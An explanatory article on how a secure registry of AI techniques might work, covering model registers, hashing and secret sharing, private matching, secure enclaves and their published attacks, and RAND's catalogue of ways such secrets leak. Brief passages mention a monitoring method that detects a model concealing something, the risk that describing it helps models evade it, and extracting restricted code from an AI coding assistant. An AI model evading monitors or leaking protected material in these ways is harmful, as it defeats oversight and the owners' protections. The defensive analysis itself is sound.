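# Secure registries of AI innovations: encryption, access, licensing and the risks of controlled sharing

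## What an AI innovation is, and what a registry of them would do

Progress in artificial intelligence depends on computing power, data, and the methods that turn them into a working model. An AI innovation, also called a cognitive or model-level innovation, is an advance in these methods, such as a new way to train a model, refine it after training, organise its reasoning or monitor it while it runs. Companies publish some of these techniques and keep others secret. A secure registry would be an organised record of such innovations, with rules on who may learn that an entry exists, who may read it and who may use it. Encryption would protect the entries, and licences would set the terms of use.

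Nobody appears to run such a registry as of December 2026, and no settled literature exists under that name. Assessing the idea means drawing on related material: a security study of the techniques themselves, a few government registers of AI models and AI companies, and one proposal for a depository of trade secrets.

### The definition and its edges

The most careful definition of an AI innovation comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insight" for any new technique, method or piece of design knowledge that makes an AI system materially more efficient, more capable, easier to deploy or better in some similar way. "Innovation" is a plainer word for the same thing. The RAND team asked twenty specialists in AI and security what counts, at a workshop in May 2025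 and in follow-up interviews, so the definition rests more on practitioners' judgement than on measurement.

The RAND text sorts insights into three groups. Training insights cover the design of the network (such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models), the training procedure, and methods for cleaning or choosing data. Developers apply post-training insights to a model that already exists, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people's preferences between answers shape how the model behaves. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model run faster or answer better, for example by storing its numbers at lower precision or by prompting it to reason step by step. A registry would have to let one entry carry several labels because the groups overlap. Mixture-of-experts designs, which send each input through only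 part of the network, appear under inference in one chapter of the RAND text and under training in an appendix.

The definition excludes chips, raw data, finished models and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Someone who steals weights can run that one model at once, while someone who steals a training method can use it on every model they train afterwards, if they have the computing power, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training with human feedback. An adversary who had obtained this technique before its publication would have gained no model, but could have made each later model far more usable.

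The boundaries of what counts as an AI innovation are slightly blurry. A new method for cleaning datasets counts, but a dataset does not. Model weights don't count either, although someone who holds them can sometimes work out the techniques behind them. General knowledge that is already public is excluded unless a company has packaged it into its own implementation.

### Three invented examples

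The definition covers very different things, and three made-up cases show how different.

**A** is a training recipe that reaches a given level of ability with one third of the computing power previously needed. **B** is a cheap post-training method that anyone can apply to an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download. **C** is a technique for monitoring models, such as detecting from a model's internal activity that it is concealing something.

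Compared with the field's general pace, A is a large gain for a single recipe, but not a revolutionary one. According to the estimate that RAND cites, the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A's threefold saving equals about 1.6 halvings, or roughly thirteen months of ordinary progress across the field.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six properties. Four of them bear on how hard a secret is to keep:

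- **Size.** A tuning trick may fit in two sentences, while a full training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code.
- **Access.** Some techniques stay with a small research team, and others are useless unless many engineers know them.
- **Medium.** The insight may sit in code, in documents, on slides for the management or only in somebody's head, and often in several of these at once.
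- **Observability.** Outsiders can infer some techniques from a model's outputs or speed, and others leave no visible trace.

The remaining two, transferability and shelf life, affect an innovation's value. Transferability is how easily the technique carries over to other models, tasks and hardware. Shelf life is how long the technique gives an advantage, which depends on whether something better replaces it and how soon someone else discovers it independently.

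On these measures, A would probably be bulky, known to many engineers and nearly invisible from outside, and only an organisation with a large computing cluster could do much with it. B is nearly the opposite, since it is short, works on publicly available models and needs no cluster. RAND's team single out post-training and inference techniques because small groups or even individuals could use them to strengthen public models. They also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. For example, the attention mechanism is central to the transformer but compact enough to leak in a conversation.

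C qualifies only because the definition is broad. A narrower one, such as "techniques that make models more capable or cheaper", would exclude it, and a registry would lose the kind of entry that is easiest to justify sharing widely.

### Hard cases

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains and attaches to a large model, while most of the model's own weights stay frozen. RAND's appendix lists adapters, and the related method of low-rank adaptation, among post-training insights. The method belongs in that category, but the file produced by a particular training run consists of learned numbers, so it counts as weights. But if the owner of B hands out an adapter file made with B, everyone who has the matching open-weight model gets much of the benefit without seeing the method. A registry that protected the text of B but did not cover such files would leave an easy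 way around its own rules.

A skill for an AI agent is plain text that the agent loads before a certain kind of task. It can count as an AI innovation, since RAND's categories include prompting methods and scaffolds (the software and instructions around a model that let it use tools and work in steps). The right test seems to be transferability. Instructions that make many models better at checking their own work are an innovation, but an explanation of how one company files its invoices is not, because it is only information about that company. When a skill does count, its text contains the whole technique, so anyone who has read it has the innovation.

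A mathematical algorithm that an AI system discovered can count as an AI innovation, because the definition does not depend on who or what made the discovery. A faster way to multiply matrices would count if it made training noticeably cheaper, much as RAND counts methods that speed up the calculations inside a chip. An algorithm that breaks a code would not count, however important or dangerous, because it does nothing for AI models. A speed-up that appears only on inputs larger than anyone uses would not count either, because the improvement has to be material.

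Negative results are the hardest to register. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, includes knowledge of what does not work among the information that an AI company could protect as a trade secret. Such knowledge prevents wasted training runs, so it fits the phrase "design know-how". But a registry could hardly list it, because a title such as "method X fails on large models" would reveal the result.

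### Four forms of registry

"Registry" could mean several things here, and the risks depend mostly on what the operator actually holds. Four forms cover the range.

| Form | What the registry holds | The entry for A |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of priority | A digital fingerprint of a document, and a date | A string of characters computed from the written recipe, the filing date, and the owner's name or a pseudonym |
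| Descriptive catalogue | A description without the method | "Training recipe for language models; cuts training compute threefold", the sizes of model on which the owner tested it, a contact, and whether a licence is available |
| Sealed deposit | The full method, encrypted, with conditions for opening it | Code, settings, instructions and records of the test runs, to be opened when a licensee has signed or a court orders it |
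| Application service | The method in working form | A running system that takes a customer's model design and data, trains the model with A, and returns the result |

Proving priority requires the least disclosure. The fingerprint, or hash, changes completely if a single letter of the document changes, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from it. In a dispute, the owner produces the recipe, others recompute the fingerprint, and a match shows that the text existed on the filing date. The match does not show that A works or that the person who filed it invented it.

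The catalogue itself can reveal valuable information. According to the Lawfare analysis, the fact that a developer is pursuing or has reached some capability can be a trade secret. If the entry for A read "cuts training compute threefold", every rival would learn that such a saving is possible and roughly where to look. A vaguer entry would protect the owner better, but a possible licensee could not tell whether A was worth asking about.

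A sealed deposit is hard to make complete, because it can hold only what somebody has written down, and part of what makes a recipe work is unwritten knowledge held by the people who run it. A licensee who opens the file for A might still need the owner's engineers to make it run.

An application service avoids handing over the method, but it suits some of the examples much better than others. It fits C fairly naturally, since the customer sends records of a model's activity and gets back warnings. For B, the customer would upload an open-weight model and receive improved weights, which may reveal something of the method and which the customer can copy without limit. For A, the operator would need a computing cluster fit for frontier training, which would make the registry an AI company.

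The nearest thing to a published design combines the first three forms. Legal60's *Trade Secrets As Supplement To Patent Protection*, a short undated article, proposes a "Trusted Depository" for secret know-how and datasets, with AI as a leading case. Owners would deposit a detailed account of their secret, and the dated deposit would serve as evidence if somebody else later patented the same thing. A browsable database would describe the deposits, show which were open to licensing and list a contact. Listing would be voluntary. Encryption, hashing and a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party can quietly alter) would secure the records. The proposal is a sketch that doesn't cover who would operate the depository or what would happen if someone broke into it. Its aim is commercial, to get more know-how licensed, and it has no provision for techniques that ought not to spread.

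### How registers of models differ

In AI policy, "registry" usually means a government list of models, or of the organisations that build or use them, rather than a list of innovations. The word can also mean the private software developers use to track versions of their models, a sense that Convergence Analysis' 2024 regulatory review, *AI Model Registries*, sets aside. The government registries matter here because they are the only working precedents, and because their designers had to decide how much to record about methods.

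Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) made the first prominent American proposal in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Developers would confidentially disclose the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of large models to a secure government office, but would keep the models and data files themselves. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful.

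A year later, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a longer proposal that Hadfield co-wrote, called for national registers that would collect as little information as possible. A developer would register a model before releasing it to the public if it passed any of several thresholds, such as 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. The entry would give the model's size, the computing power and amount of data used to train it, its functions, its safety test results and its security measures, and the developer would confirm or update it twice a year. The summary list of fields omits training methods, which the 2023 proposal had named. The entry would also include a high-level description of the architecture, with enough detail for an expert to tell the model from similar ones but too little for anyone to copy it.

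They gave two reasons for this restraint. Companies would resist handing over their commercial advantages, and techniques for training frontier models could help people build such models without the knowledge or tools to do so safely. They said administrators should be "extremely cautious" about storing anything that could advance the frontier. They recommended that only approved officials see the entries, and that a public portal confirm only whether a given model was registered.

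They also refused to attach licences or mandatory standards to the register. Under a licensing scheme, a government decides who may engage in an activity, and they thought safety testing and security practice in AI were too immature in 2024 for a government to do this with confidence. The register could become a foundation for licensing later. The most detailed design for a model register therefore deliberately omits the techniques and licences that a registry of innovations would be built around.

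Most of the filing duties that governments have imposed are older than that design. China's system, binding since 2022, is the largest. In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) counted 5,822 registered algorithms from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. Providers of public-facing AI services must file before launch and report changes within ten working days. They submit a security self-assessment and technical details. For large models, they also submit their data-labelling rules, lists of blocked keywords and test questions. The public sees only basic facts such as the name, category, provider and purpose, in Word files that the regulator posts in batches. Pi and colleagues point out that it is uncertain whether officials can check so much technical material.

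Britain's register, by contrast, covers the algorithmic tools of public bodies. It publishes nearly everything and held about eighty records in 2025, but bodies that fail to file face no penalty. In the European Union, the AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, but *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), an evaluation of registers in Germany, found no working EU database open to the public in February 2026. This casts doubt on a prediction in the Legal60 article that the database would "very soon" supply the technical basis for a trade-secret depository.

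The newest scheme is New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in final form in March 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must file its names, its addresses and, if it is privately held, a list of every owner of 5 per cent or more. It must file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes, and large developers share the cost of administering the duty. The resulting register lists companies, but the Act separately requires a public report on each new frontier model, from which the developer may remove trade secrets.

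None of these four schemes requires anyone to file a technique as such. China's comes closest, but its filing duty applies only to services that the public can use, so a company that kept A for internal research would have nothing to file.

Yet innovations undermine the thresholds on which some of these rules depend. If a developer uses A to train a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the run falls well below New York's threshold. But its effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the methods, equals 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations with the older recipe, which would have been above the threshold. McKernon and colleagues anticipated this problem and advised regulators to keep revising their thresholds. To do that well, regulators need to know that techniques like A exist.

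### What a registry would be for, and where its purposes collide

Meeting that need is one of at least four purposes that a registry of innovations might serve. It could secure credit for inventors, help them get paid, give governments some oversight, or coordinate sharing so that a technique reaches the people who should have it and not others. Pi and colleagues found that model registers already serve different purposes depending on their design. In China, filing is required to enter the market, and it has also become a tool of industrial policy. Shenzhen pays subsidies of up to one million yuan per registered algorithm. A registry of innovations that paid for each entry would encourage people to register trivial ones.

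Regulators need little information about some innovations and much more about others. To correct a compute threshold after the arrival of A, a regulator needs only the factor of three, not the recipe, so a confidential catalogue would be enough. For B, the regulator has to find out what an open-weight model can do after someone has applied the method to it, which requires either having the method or having someone else run it on the regulator's behalf. The entries that most need inspection are therefore the ones that would do the most damage if the inspector's copy leaked.

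Payment and safety also conflict over B. Its owner earns most by licensing it to as many customers as possible, but each new customer is another place from which it can leak. Legal60 argues that secrecy wastes effort because companies spend money solving problems that others have already solved in private. This is a fair complaint about most techniques, but when a technique makes public models dangerous, having to rediscover it also delays others, which some people would welcome.

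For C the conflict is reversed. It would be safest for every developer to start using C quickly and free of charge, but then its inventor would get only credit. In that case, publishing C openly, with proof of who invented it first, would work better than keeping it in a sealed file, unless a full description would help someone build models that evade it.

Time limits all four purposes. At the field's average pace, others match the saving from A in about thirteen months, and RAND's team notes that some insights give an advantage for only weeks. McKernon and colleagues thought twice-yearly updates suitable for models, but at that rate nearly half of A's useful life would pass between updates. If licensing took as long, the buyer would receive a recipe that was already becoming outdated.

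## Encryption and use without disclosure

Suppose the owner of B, the cheap post-training method for open-weight models, deposits it in a registry, and a licensee later uses it. Cryptography can protect B until somebody reads it, but much more strongly at some stages than at others.

### Proving the date

The owner starts by writing B down and computing its hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the document, but a rival can work forwards. If entries are short and follow a standard form, the rival can write out millions of plausible ones, hash each, and see whether any of the results appears in the registry. The owner prevents this with a salt, a long random number that goes into the hash along with the document:

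commitment = hash(salt, document)

A 256-bit salt has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so even a rival who guessed B word for word could not confirm the guess. In a dispute, the owner has to reveal both the salt and the document. The owner cannot substitute a different document, because nobody can feasibly find another one that gives the same hash.

Someone other than the owner has to supply the date. It is safer for the registry to combine each day's hashes into one and publish the result where nobody can quietly change it, such as in a newspaper, than to sign each hash with its time of arrival, because a dishonest operator could backdate a signature. The usual tool is a hash tree, which Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use to cover many computations with a single signature. With four entries, the operator hashes the first two together and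 the last two together, then hashes the two results into a single "root". The owner of the third entry can prove that it went into the root by showing the hash of the fourth and the combined hash of the first two. If the entries have salts, this reveals nothing about what the others contain. For a million entries, the proof needs only about twenty hashes.

Even with these measures, someone could file a thousand speculative descriptions and later reveal only the one that turned out to work. A fee for each filing would make this expensive, though not impossible.

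### Locking the entry and splitting the key

A hash proves a date but does not store the text, so a sealed deposit also needs encryption. The owner encrypts the full text of B with a random key used for no other entry. A thief who gets that key can read only B, and a licensee who has it cannot open A. Without the key, the encrypted file reveals little except its length. The length alone would distinguish B from the much longer A, so the owner should pad short entries with meaningless data to a standard size.

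The registry now depends on whoever holds the key. A single keeper could read B, sell it, or lose the key and lock everyone out. Appointing somebody to watch over information creates another well-informed party who could misuse it, which Bluemke, Collins and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. The registry can reduce the problem by splitting the key among several custodians so that none of them can open anything alone.

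The standard method comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir. Take a key small enough to follow by hand, the number 7, and suppose that any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The owner picks a slope at random, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The key is the height of the line at x = 0, and each custodian gets one other point on it:

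- x = 1 gives 10, so the first share is (1, 10).
- x = 2 gives 13, which leaves 2, so the second share is (2, 2).
- x = 3 gives 16, which leaves 5, so the third share is (3, 5).

Two points determine a line. The first two shares give a slope of 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the line's value at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third shares give the same slope, 5 − 2 = 3, and the value at x = 0 is 2 − 6 = −4, which also equals 7 modulo 11.

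A custodian with only (1, 10) knows that the key plus the slope equals 10. Each of the eleven possible keys fits a different slope, so a key of 0 would mean a slope of 10 and a key of 1 would mean a slope of 9. Since the owner chose the slope at random, every key remains equally likely. Unlike ordinary encryption, this guarantee holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Real systems use a prime number larger than any possible key. To require three custodians instead of two, the owner replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

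A patient thief might still collect shares one at a time over several years. SecureDNA, a system that checks orders for synthetic DNA against a secret list of hazards, counters this by changing the shares regularly. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes an update process in which nobody ever reassembles the key. In the small example, the custodians could jointly add a random line that passes through zero, such as 5x. The new line is 7 + 8x and the new shares are (1, 4), (2, 1) and (3, 9). The key is still 7, but a thief who combines the old share (1, 10) with the new share (2, 1) gets 8, so a thief now has to steal two shares between one update and the next.

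### Checking whether an entry already exists

Before depositing B, its owner may want to check whether the registry already holds it, without showing B to the operator. The operator also wants to keep everybody else's entries hidden from the owner. Cryptographers call this problem private set intersection, or private matching, and SecureDNA solves a version of it in daily use.

Companies that make DNA to order need to know whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous virus. But the order may be a trade secret, and the list of hazards could help somebody evade the check or build a weapon. SecureDNA, which launched in late 2022, cuts each order into every possible stretch of 30 or 42 DNA letters, also translates it into short protein fragments, and looks for exact matches with sequences from known hazards.

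Comparing plain hashes would not keep either side's sequences secret, because the stretches of DNA are so short that an attacker could hash possible sequences until one matched. Salting doesn't help, since both sides would need the same salt to compare hashes. SecureDNA therefore uses a secret key in the hashing, held by separate keyservers. The DNA company gets its stretches hashed with this key without learning the key or revealing the stretches to the keyservers.

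A toy version modulo 23 shows how this is possible. The company turns a stretch of DNA into a number, say 3. It picks a random power, 4, and sends the keyserver 3⁴, which is 12 modulo 23. The keyserver's secret key is 5, so it returns 12⁵, which is 18. The company then undoes its own power of 4 by raising 18 to the third power, which gives 13. This works because powers of 3 repeat every eleven steps modulo 23, and 4 × 3 is one more than 11. The result, 13, is 3⁵, the number the keyserver would have produced from the original 3. The keyserver's operator has seen only the 12, which any other stretch could have produced with a different random power. The company then sends the 13 to a database of hazards that have gone through the same process, and the database operator reports whether it is there. In the full system, Shamir's scheme splits the key across several keyservers, with three out of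 five needed in Baum and colleagues' illustration.

Baum and colleagues ran their prototype on about 67 million letters of DNA from American, European and Chinese providers, and every order it refused was closely related to the hazard it matched. The prototype could screen ten billion letters a year for about $8,000. A registry with a few hundred thousand entries would be a much smaller job.

But if a match tells the owner of B that the registry already holds it, the same match would tell anyone who had guessed B and wanted to know whether some company was using it. The defence is to limit how many questions each user can ask. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found a flaw in how SecureDNA enforced this limit, though they did not break its cryptography. At login, the DNA company could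 verify the servers, but the servers could not verify the company. An attacker who lured an honest company into connecting to a corrupt server could therefore pose as that company and get around the limit. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixed this.

SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the hazard list secret was not very important to them, partly because most known hazards are already public, and that they also watch for suspicious behaviour. A leak would matter more for a registry of innovations, because its sealed entries would be valuable only while unpublished.

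### Two descriptions of one idea

SecureDNA's matching works because biologists first turned the vague question of whether a sequence is dangerous into an exact one. They listed the essential stretches of each hazard and computed in advance many of the mutations that would still function. Nobody can list every way of describing a training method. "Shrink step size smoothly as training proceeds" and "decay the learning rate gradually over each run" mean the same thing but have no words in common, so their hashes would be unrelated. Comparing code instead of prose does not solve this, since two engineers can write the same method in different languages. Descriptions with similar wording can also differ in substance, as when one recipe raises a setting that another lowers.

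Duddu and He illustrate the same difficulty with two banks that want to know whether they have flagged similar kinds of fraud. One has recorded a "customer making sub-$10k deposits" and the other an "account splitting deposits below threshold". Existing private matching methods would miss this match because they find only identical items or close variants. Duddu and He instead let a language model read both lists inside a protected area of a computer chip, where even the machine's operator cannot look, and release only the answer.

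The answer can still leak the inputs, because a clever question may get the model to repeat or paraphrase them. Duddu and He trained the model to resist such questions and added a second model that checks each answer and rewrites it if necessary. They also made every answer take the same time to generate, since a longer wait could reveal a longer list of matches. In their tests, leakage was negligible and the model did its task almost as well as before.

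Those tests were easier than the job a registry would have. In the matching task, the model sorted 250 Wikipedia abstracts into fourteen broad categories, which is far simpler than deciding whether two post-training methods are really the same. The protected information was specific items in a text, such as names, which a checker can look for. In B the secret is the idea itself, so an explanation of why B matches another entry could easily reveal it. A registry using this approach should probably return only "likely match" or "no match found", and accept that some answers will be wrong.

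### Running a recipe without showing it

Once B is in the registry, a licensee may want to benefit from it but not necessarily to read it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes between software as information, which people can read and copy, and software as a tool, which people can use. A developer can let others use the tool through a controlled connection while withholding the information needed to rebuild it.

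The case for doing this is that practical knowledge is hard to share in part. Somebody can reveal one fact from a medical record and withhold the rest, but Shevlane argues that instructions have no comparable "sweet spot" at which the reader knows enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers worried about the offensive replies of their chatbot, DialoGPT, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a replacement online had full use of it. A registry that published B with one step missing would run into the same problem. With a service, the owner can set quotas, refuse certain uses and withdraw access later.

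Shevlane wrote mainly about trained models, but added that the same principles could cover the software used to train them, such as B. The chapter also suggested a "GitHub for structured access", named after the website where programmers share code. It would host models from many developers, and a central body would decide who could do what with each. A version that hosted methods instead of models would be close to the application service described earlier.

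Without further protection, whoever ran this service could read B and copy the licensee's model. The protected area of a chip that Duddu and He used for matching can prevent both. Engineers call it a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave. It encrypts the memory that a program uses, keeps other software on the machine out, and can prove to outsiders which program is running. A licensed use of B could go like this:

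1. The operator starts a simple program in the enclave. Its code is public, and all it does is load a recipe, apply it to a model and return the result.
2. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains a hash of the program and a random number that the custodians have just chosen. The random number shows that the statement is fresh and not a copy of an old one.
3. The custodians check the signature with the chipmaker's public key and compare the hash with that of the program they approved. If both are correct, enough of them send their shares of B's key in a form that only the enclave can decrypt.
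4. The program rebuilds the key, decrypts B, and applies it to the model that the licensee has uploaded in encrypted form.
5. The program returns the improved model with a second signed statement, which contains hashes of the recipe, the uploaded model and the result. It then erases the key.

The last statement lets the licensee confirm that the program used the recipe in the registry and not a cheaper substitute. Enclaves also slow computation only slightly. Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which the overhead was less than 7 per cent.

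A drawback of privacy for the licensee is that the operator cannot see what kind of model somebody has uploaded, so any check for misuse must also run inside the enclave.

### Computing on encrypted data

Two other techniques allow use without disclosure and don't require anyone to trust a chip. In one, homomorphic encryption, a server calculates with encrypted numbers and gets an encrypted answer that only the customer can read. The type commonly used for language models can only add and multiply, so the server has to approximate every other operation with sums and products. After a certain number of multiplications, the server must also refresh the encrypted data, which is slow.

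In secure multi-party computation, several parties each hold a share of the data and calculate together. Shamir's scheme allows a simple case, addition. Suppose the three custodians, who hold the shares 10, 2 and 5 of the secret 7, also hold shares of a second secret, 2. These shares are 3, 4 and 5, from the line 2 + x. Each custodian adds their two shares modulo 11, and the results are 2, 6 and 10. These lie on the line 9 + 4x, so any two custodians can recover the sum, 9, although none of them has seen the 7 or the 2. Multiplication is harder and generally requires the custodians to exchange messages. The more complicated functions inside a language model take many rounds of messages.

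*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run language models and similar networks in these ways. The table shows how long four of the approaches take to produce one token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. An ordinary 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds.

| Approach | Published results, models of 7 to 13 billion parameters | Projection for 70 billion parameters |
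|---|---|---|
| Multi-party, two parties with keys prepared beforehand | 23 to 38 seconds | about 2 minutes |
| Multi-party, three parties | 164 seconds | about 27 minutes |
| Two parties, combining both techniques | 832 seconds | about 2.3 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption, one request at a time | about 28 minutes | about 4 hours |

The rows are only a rough guide to which approach is faster, since the systems ran on different hardware and offered different kinds of security. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems could be compared directly. The first row also leaves out the preparation, which for a 70-billion-parameter model would mean sending about 1.4 terabytes of keys. The size of the gap is clear, however, and Das and colleagues put it at three to five orders of magnitude. The largest model anyone had run with full cryptographic protection had 13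 billion parameters, a record set in 2024.

Homomorphic encryption has improved quickly since those results. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported running an 8-billion-parameter model on an encrypted text of 128 tokens in 366 seconds on a single high-end graphics chip. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported times of 94.5 seconds for a text of the same length on one such chip and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times cover reading the text, not writing a reply, so they do not fit into the table. They are fast for homomorphic encryption but still far too slow for most commercial uses.

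Fan and colleagues' system also protects only one side, encrypting the customer's text but leaving the model readable on the server. This would suit an owner who runs the service personally and wants to reassure licensees about their data, but it would not hide B from a registry running the service for the owner.

Training is harder still, and both A and B involve training. *SecP-Tuning* (2025), a multi-party method for adapting language models, is one of the few attempts, and it describes the calculations needed for fine-tuning as underexplored compared with those for running a finished model. Cost rules out encrypted computation for A anyway. A cuts the cost of training to a third, so even a thousandfold slowdown, the low end of the range for running models, would leave the licensee paying over three hundred times as much as for ordinary training without A. In an enclave with 7 per cent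 overhead, the licensee would pay about 36 per cent of the ordinary cost.

The best candidate is C, the monitoring technique. If it is little more than a weighted sum of readings from inside a model, it consists of additions and multiplications, which homomorphic encryption handles well. A developer could send encrypted readings to C's owner and get back an encrypted warning, without revealing anything about the model's internal activity.

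### Attacks on enclaves

For A and B, then, a registry would have to rely on enclaves, which researchers have broken repeatedly. Three attacks on server chips, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, became public in the autumn of 2025. All require physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker can use TEE.fail to extract secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors. Some of these keys sign attestations, and with them an attacker can also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips, so that a computation appears to run in an enclave when it does not.

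AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for the attack because physical attacks are outside what its technology is meant to stop. Intel restated its own similar position in *TEE.fail* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that the advice after WireTap was to keep servers in physically secure places and use cloud providers that guard their buildings. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, objects that physical access is exactly the threat that enclaves are supposed to withstand.

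For a registry, the disagreement is mainly about where the machine is. If it is in a guarded building that the registry controls, an attacker has to get in or bribe someone who works there. If it is in the licensee's data centre, the enclave has to hide the recipe from the party with physical access to the machine. A forged attestation would be enough to make the custodians send B's key to an unprotected computer. The registry should therefore keep B on its own machines, which it can afford to do because B is cheap to run. This is much less practical for A, because the licensee is likely to be the one with the large computing cluster.

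Physical security does not stop every attack. Researchers found that a dishonest cloud company could infer secrets from the way a protected program used shared parts of the chip. Intel responded in *TDXRay* (April 2026) that careful programming inside the enclave can prevent this. Fabricked, an attack on AMD's servers, went further. According to Tom's Hardware, it gave a dishonest host full access to the protected memory and the ability to forge attestations, without physical access and with a success rate of 100 per cent. An enclave still makes theft harder for an ordinary employee or an outside hacker, but it is weak protection for a very valuable secret against the company that runs the machine, or a government that can give that company orders.

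### What the result gives away

Even a perfect enclave has to return an output, and that output can reveal the recipe. The licensee sent in an open-weight model and receives an improved version, so subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the exact change that B made. One such difference may be hard to interpret, but a licensee who can send in many models, including tiny ones designed for the purpose, can see how the change depends on the input and gradually work out the rule. Bluemke and colleagues call protection against this kind of inference "output privacy". The main tool for it, differential privacy, adds random noise so that no single item in the input has much influence on the result. That works for one patient's record among thousands, but not for a recipe, which has to influence the result substantially to be useful.

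The operator could limit the number of runs and reject strange or very small models. A stricter option is to keep the improved model on the registry's servers and let the licensee do nothing but send it questions, which is how Shevlane's structured access normally works. The licensee then never sees the weights. A determined licensee could still train a copy on the answers, and Shevlane recommends quotas for this reason too. Many licensees of B would find the restriction unacceptable, because they want an open-weight model that they can run themselves.

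Some licensees will insist on reading the recipe, perhaps because their engineers need to adapt it. Once they have read it, encryption no longer protects B. Bluemke and colleagues call this the copy problem. After somebody shares information, usually no technical limit stops the recipient from passing it on. The custodians can change their shares, refuse the next request or destroy the key, but an engineer who has understood the recipe can still take it to another employer. If the method fits in two sentences, a single reading effectively discloses it for good. The registry should therefore let licensees try B as a service first, and treat each decision to open the file as irreversible.

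## Access controls and how innovations leak

Once someone such as an inspector or a licensee's engineer has to read a registry entry, its secrecy depends on people and the computers they use. The registry can still decide who reads the entry, on what machine and for how long.

### Opening one entry

When an engineer at a licensed company asks to read B, the registry must first verify her identity, for example with a password and a physical security key, and confirm with her employer that she still works there. Most systems then look up her role. Under role-based access control, permissions belong to jobs, so licensed engineers may open recipes while auditors may see only test results. This is simple to run but coarse, because a role that lets her open B may also let her open A.

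Attribute-based access control checks a combination of facts about the reader, the file and the situation. The rule for B might let a reader open it only if her employer holds a current licence for B, her name is on B's list, and she is using one of the registry's own computers. If she moves to another project, her name comes off the list and she loses access, even though her job title has not changed.

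A requester who meets every condition may still not need the whole file. If she only wants to know which models an innovation works on, the owner can write her a paragraph answering that question. Security practitioners call this principle "need to know".

For the most sensitive techniques, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that no one be able to open the file alone. In a registry, the owner and a registry officer might both have to approve access, much as a split key needs several custodians. The protection is weaker if the second person approves requests without checking them, which is likely when forty arrive in a day.

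Access should also expire automatically. The RAND team recommend granting it for a short time and a stated reason, and recording every use. They suggest keeping the most important logs in storage that nobody can overwrite, so that an intruder cannot erase the evidence. They also suggest marking each reader's copy, or planting slightly altered versions of a recipe, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. Both ideas suit a company's own staff better than a registry's customers. The mark is lost if an engineer retells B in her own words, and a licensee who has paid for A will not want a version with a wrong setting.

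When the licence ends, the registry can revoke the licensee's rights on every system and destroy the keys to any copies. She then loses most of A, but B is short enough to remember, so the checks before the first reading matter most.

### How RAND's team studied leaks

The best evidence on how such secrets escape is a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which RAND published in July 2026. They adapted an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights and consulted twenty specialists, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. Participants judged which attack methods were feasible for adversaries of different strengths and how well various defences would work.

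The team converted yes-or-no judgements into a five-point scale. They then compared attackers' perceived abilities with the perceived strength of the defences to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, searched the literature for past thefts, and collected comments on a draft.

The result is a catalogue of 44 methods of attack, or "attack vectors", in nine categories.

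| Category | Number of methods | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Attacking software that lacks the latest security update |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Exploiting a flaw in the login system |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding a forgotten copy with weaker protection |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Getting restricted code from an AI coding assistant |
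| Human intelligence | 7 | Drawing secrets out of a researcher in conversation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | Photographing a whiteboard through a window |
| Physical access | 9 | Reading a laptop screen over somebody's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | Tampering with open-source software that the company uses |

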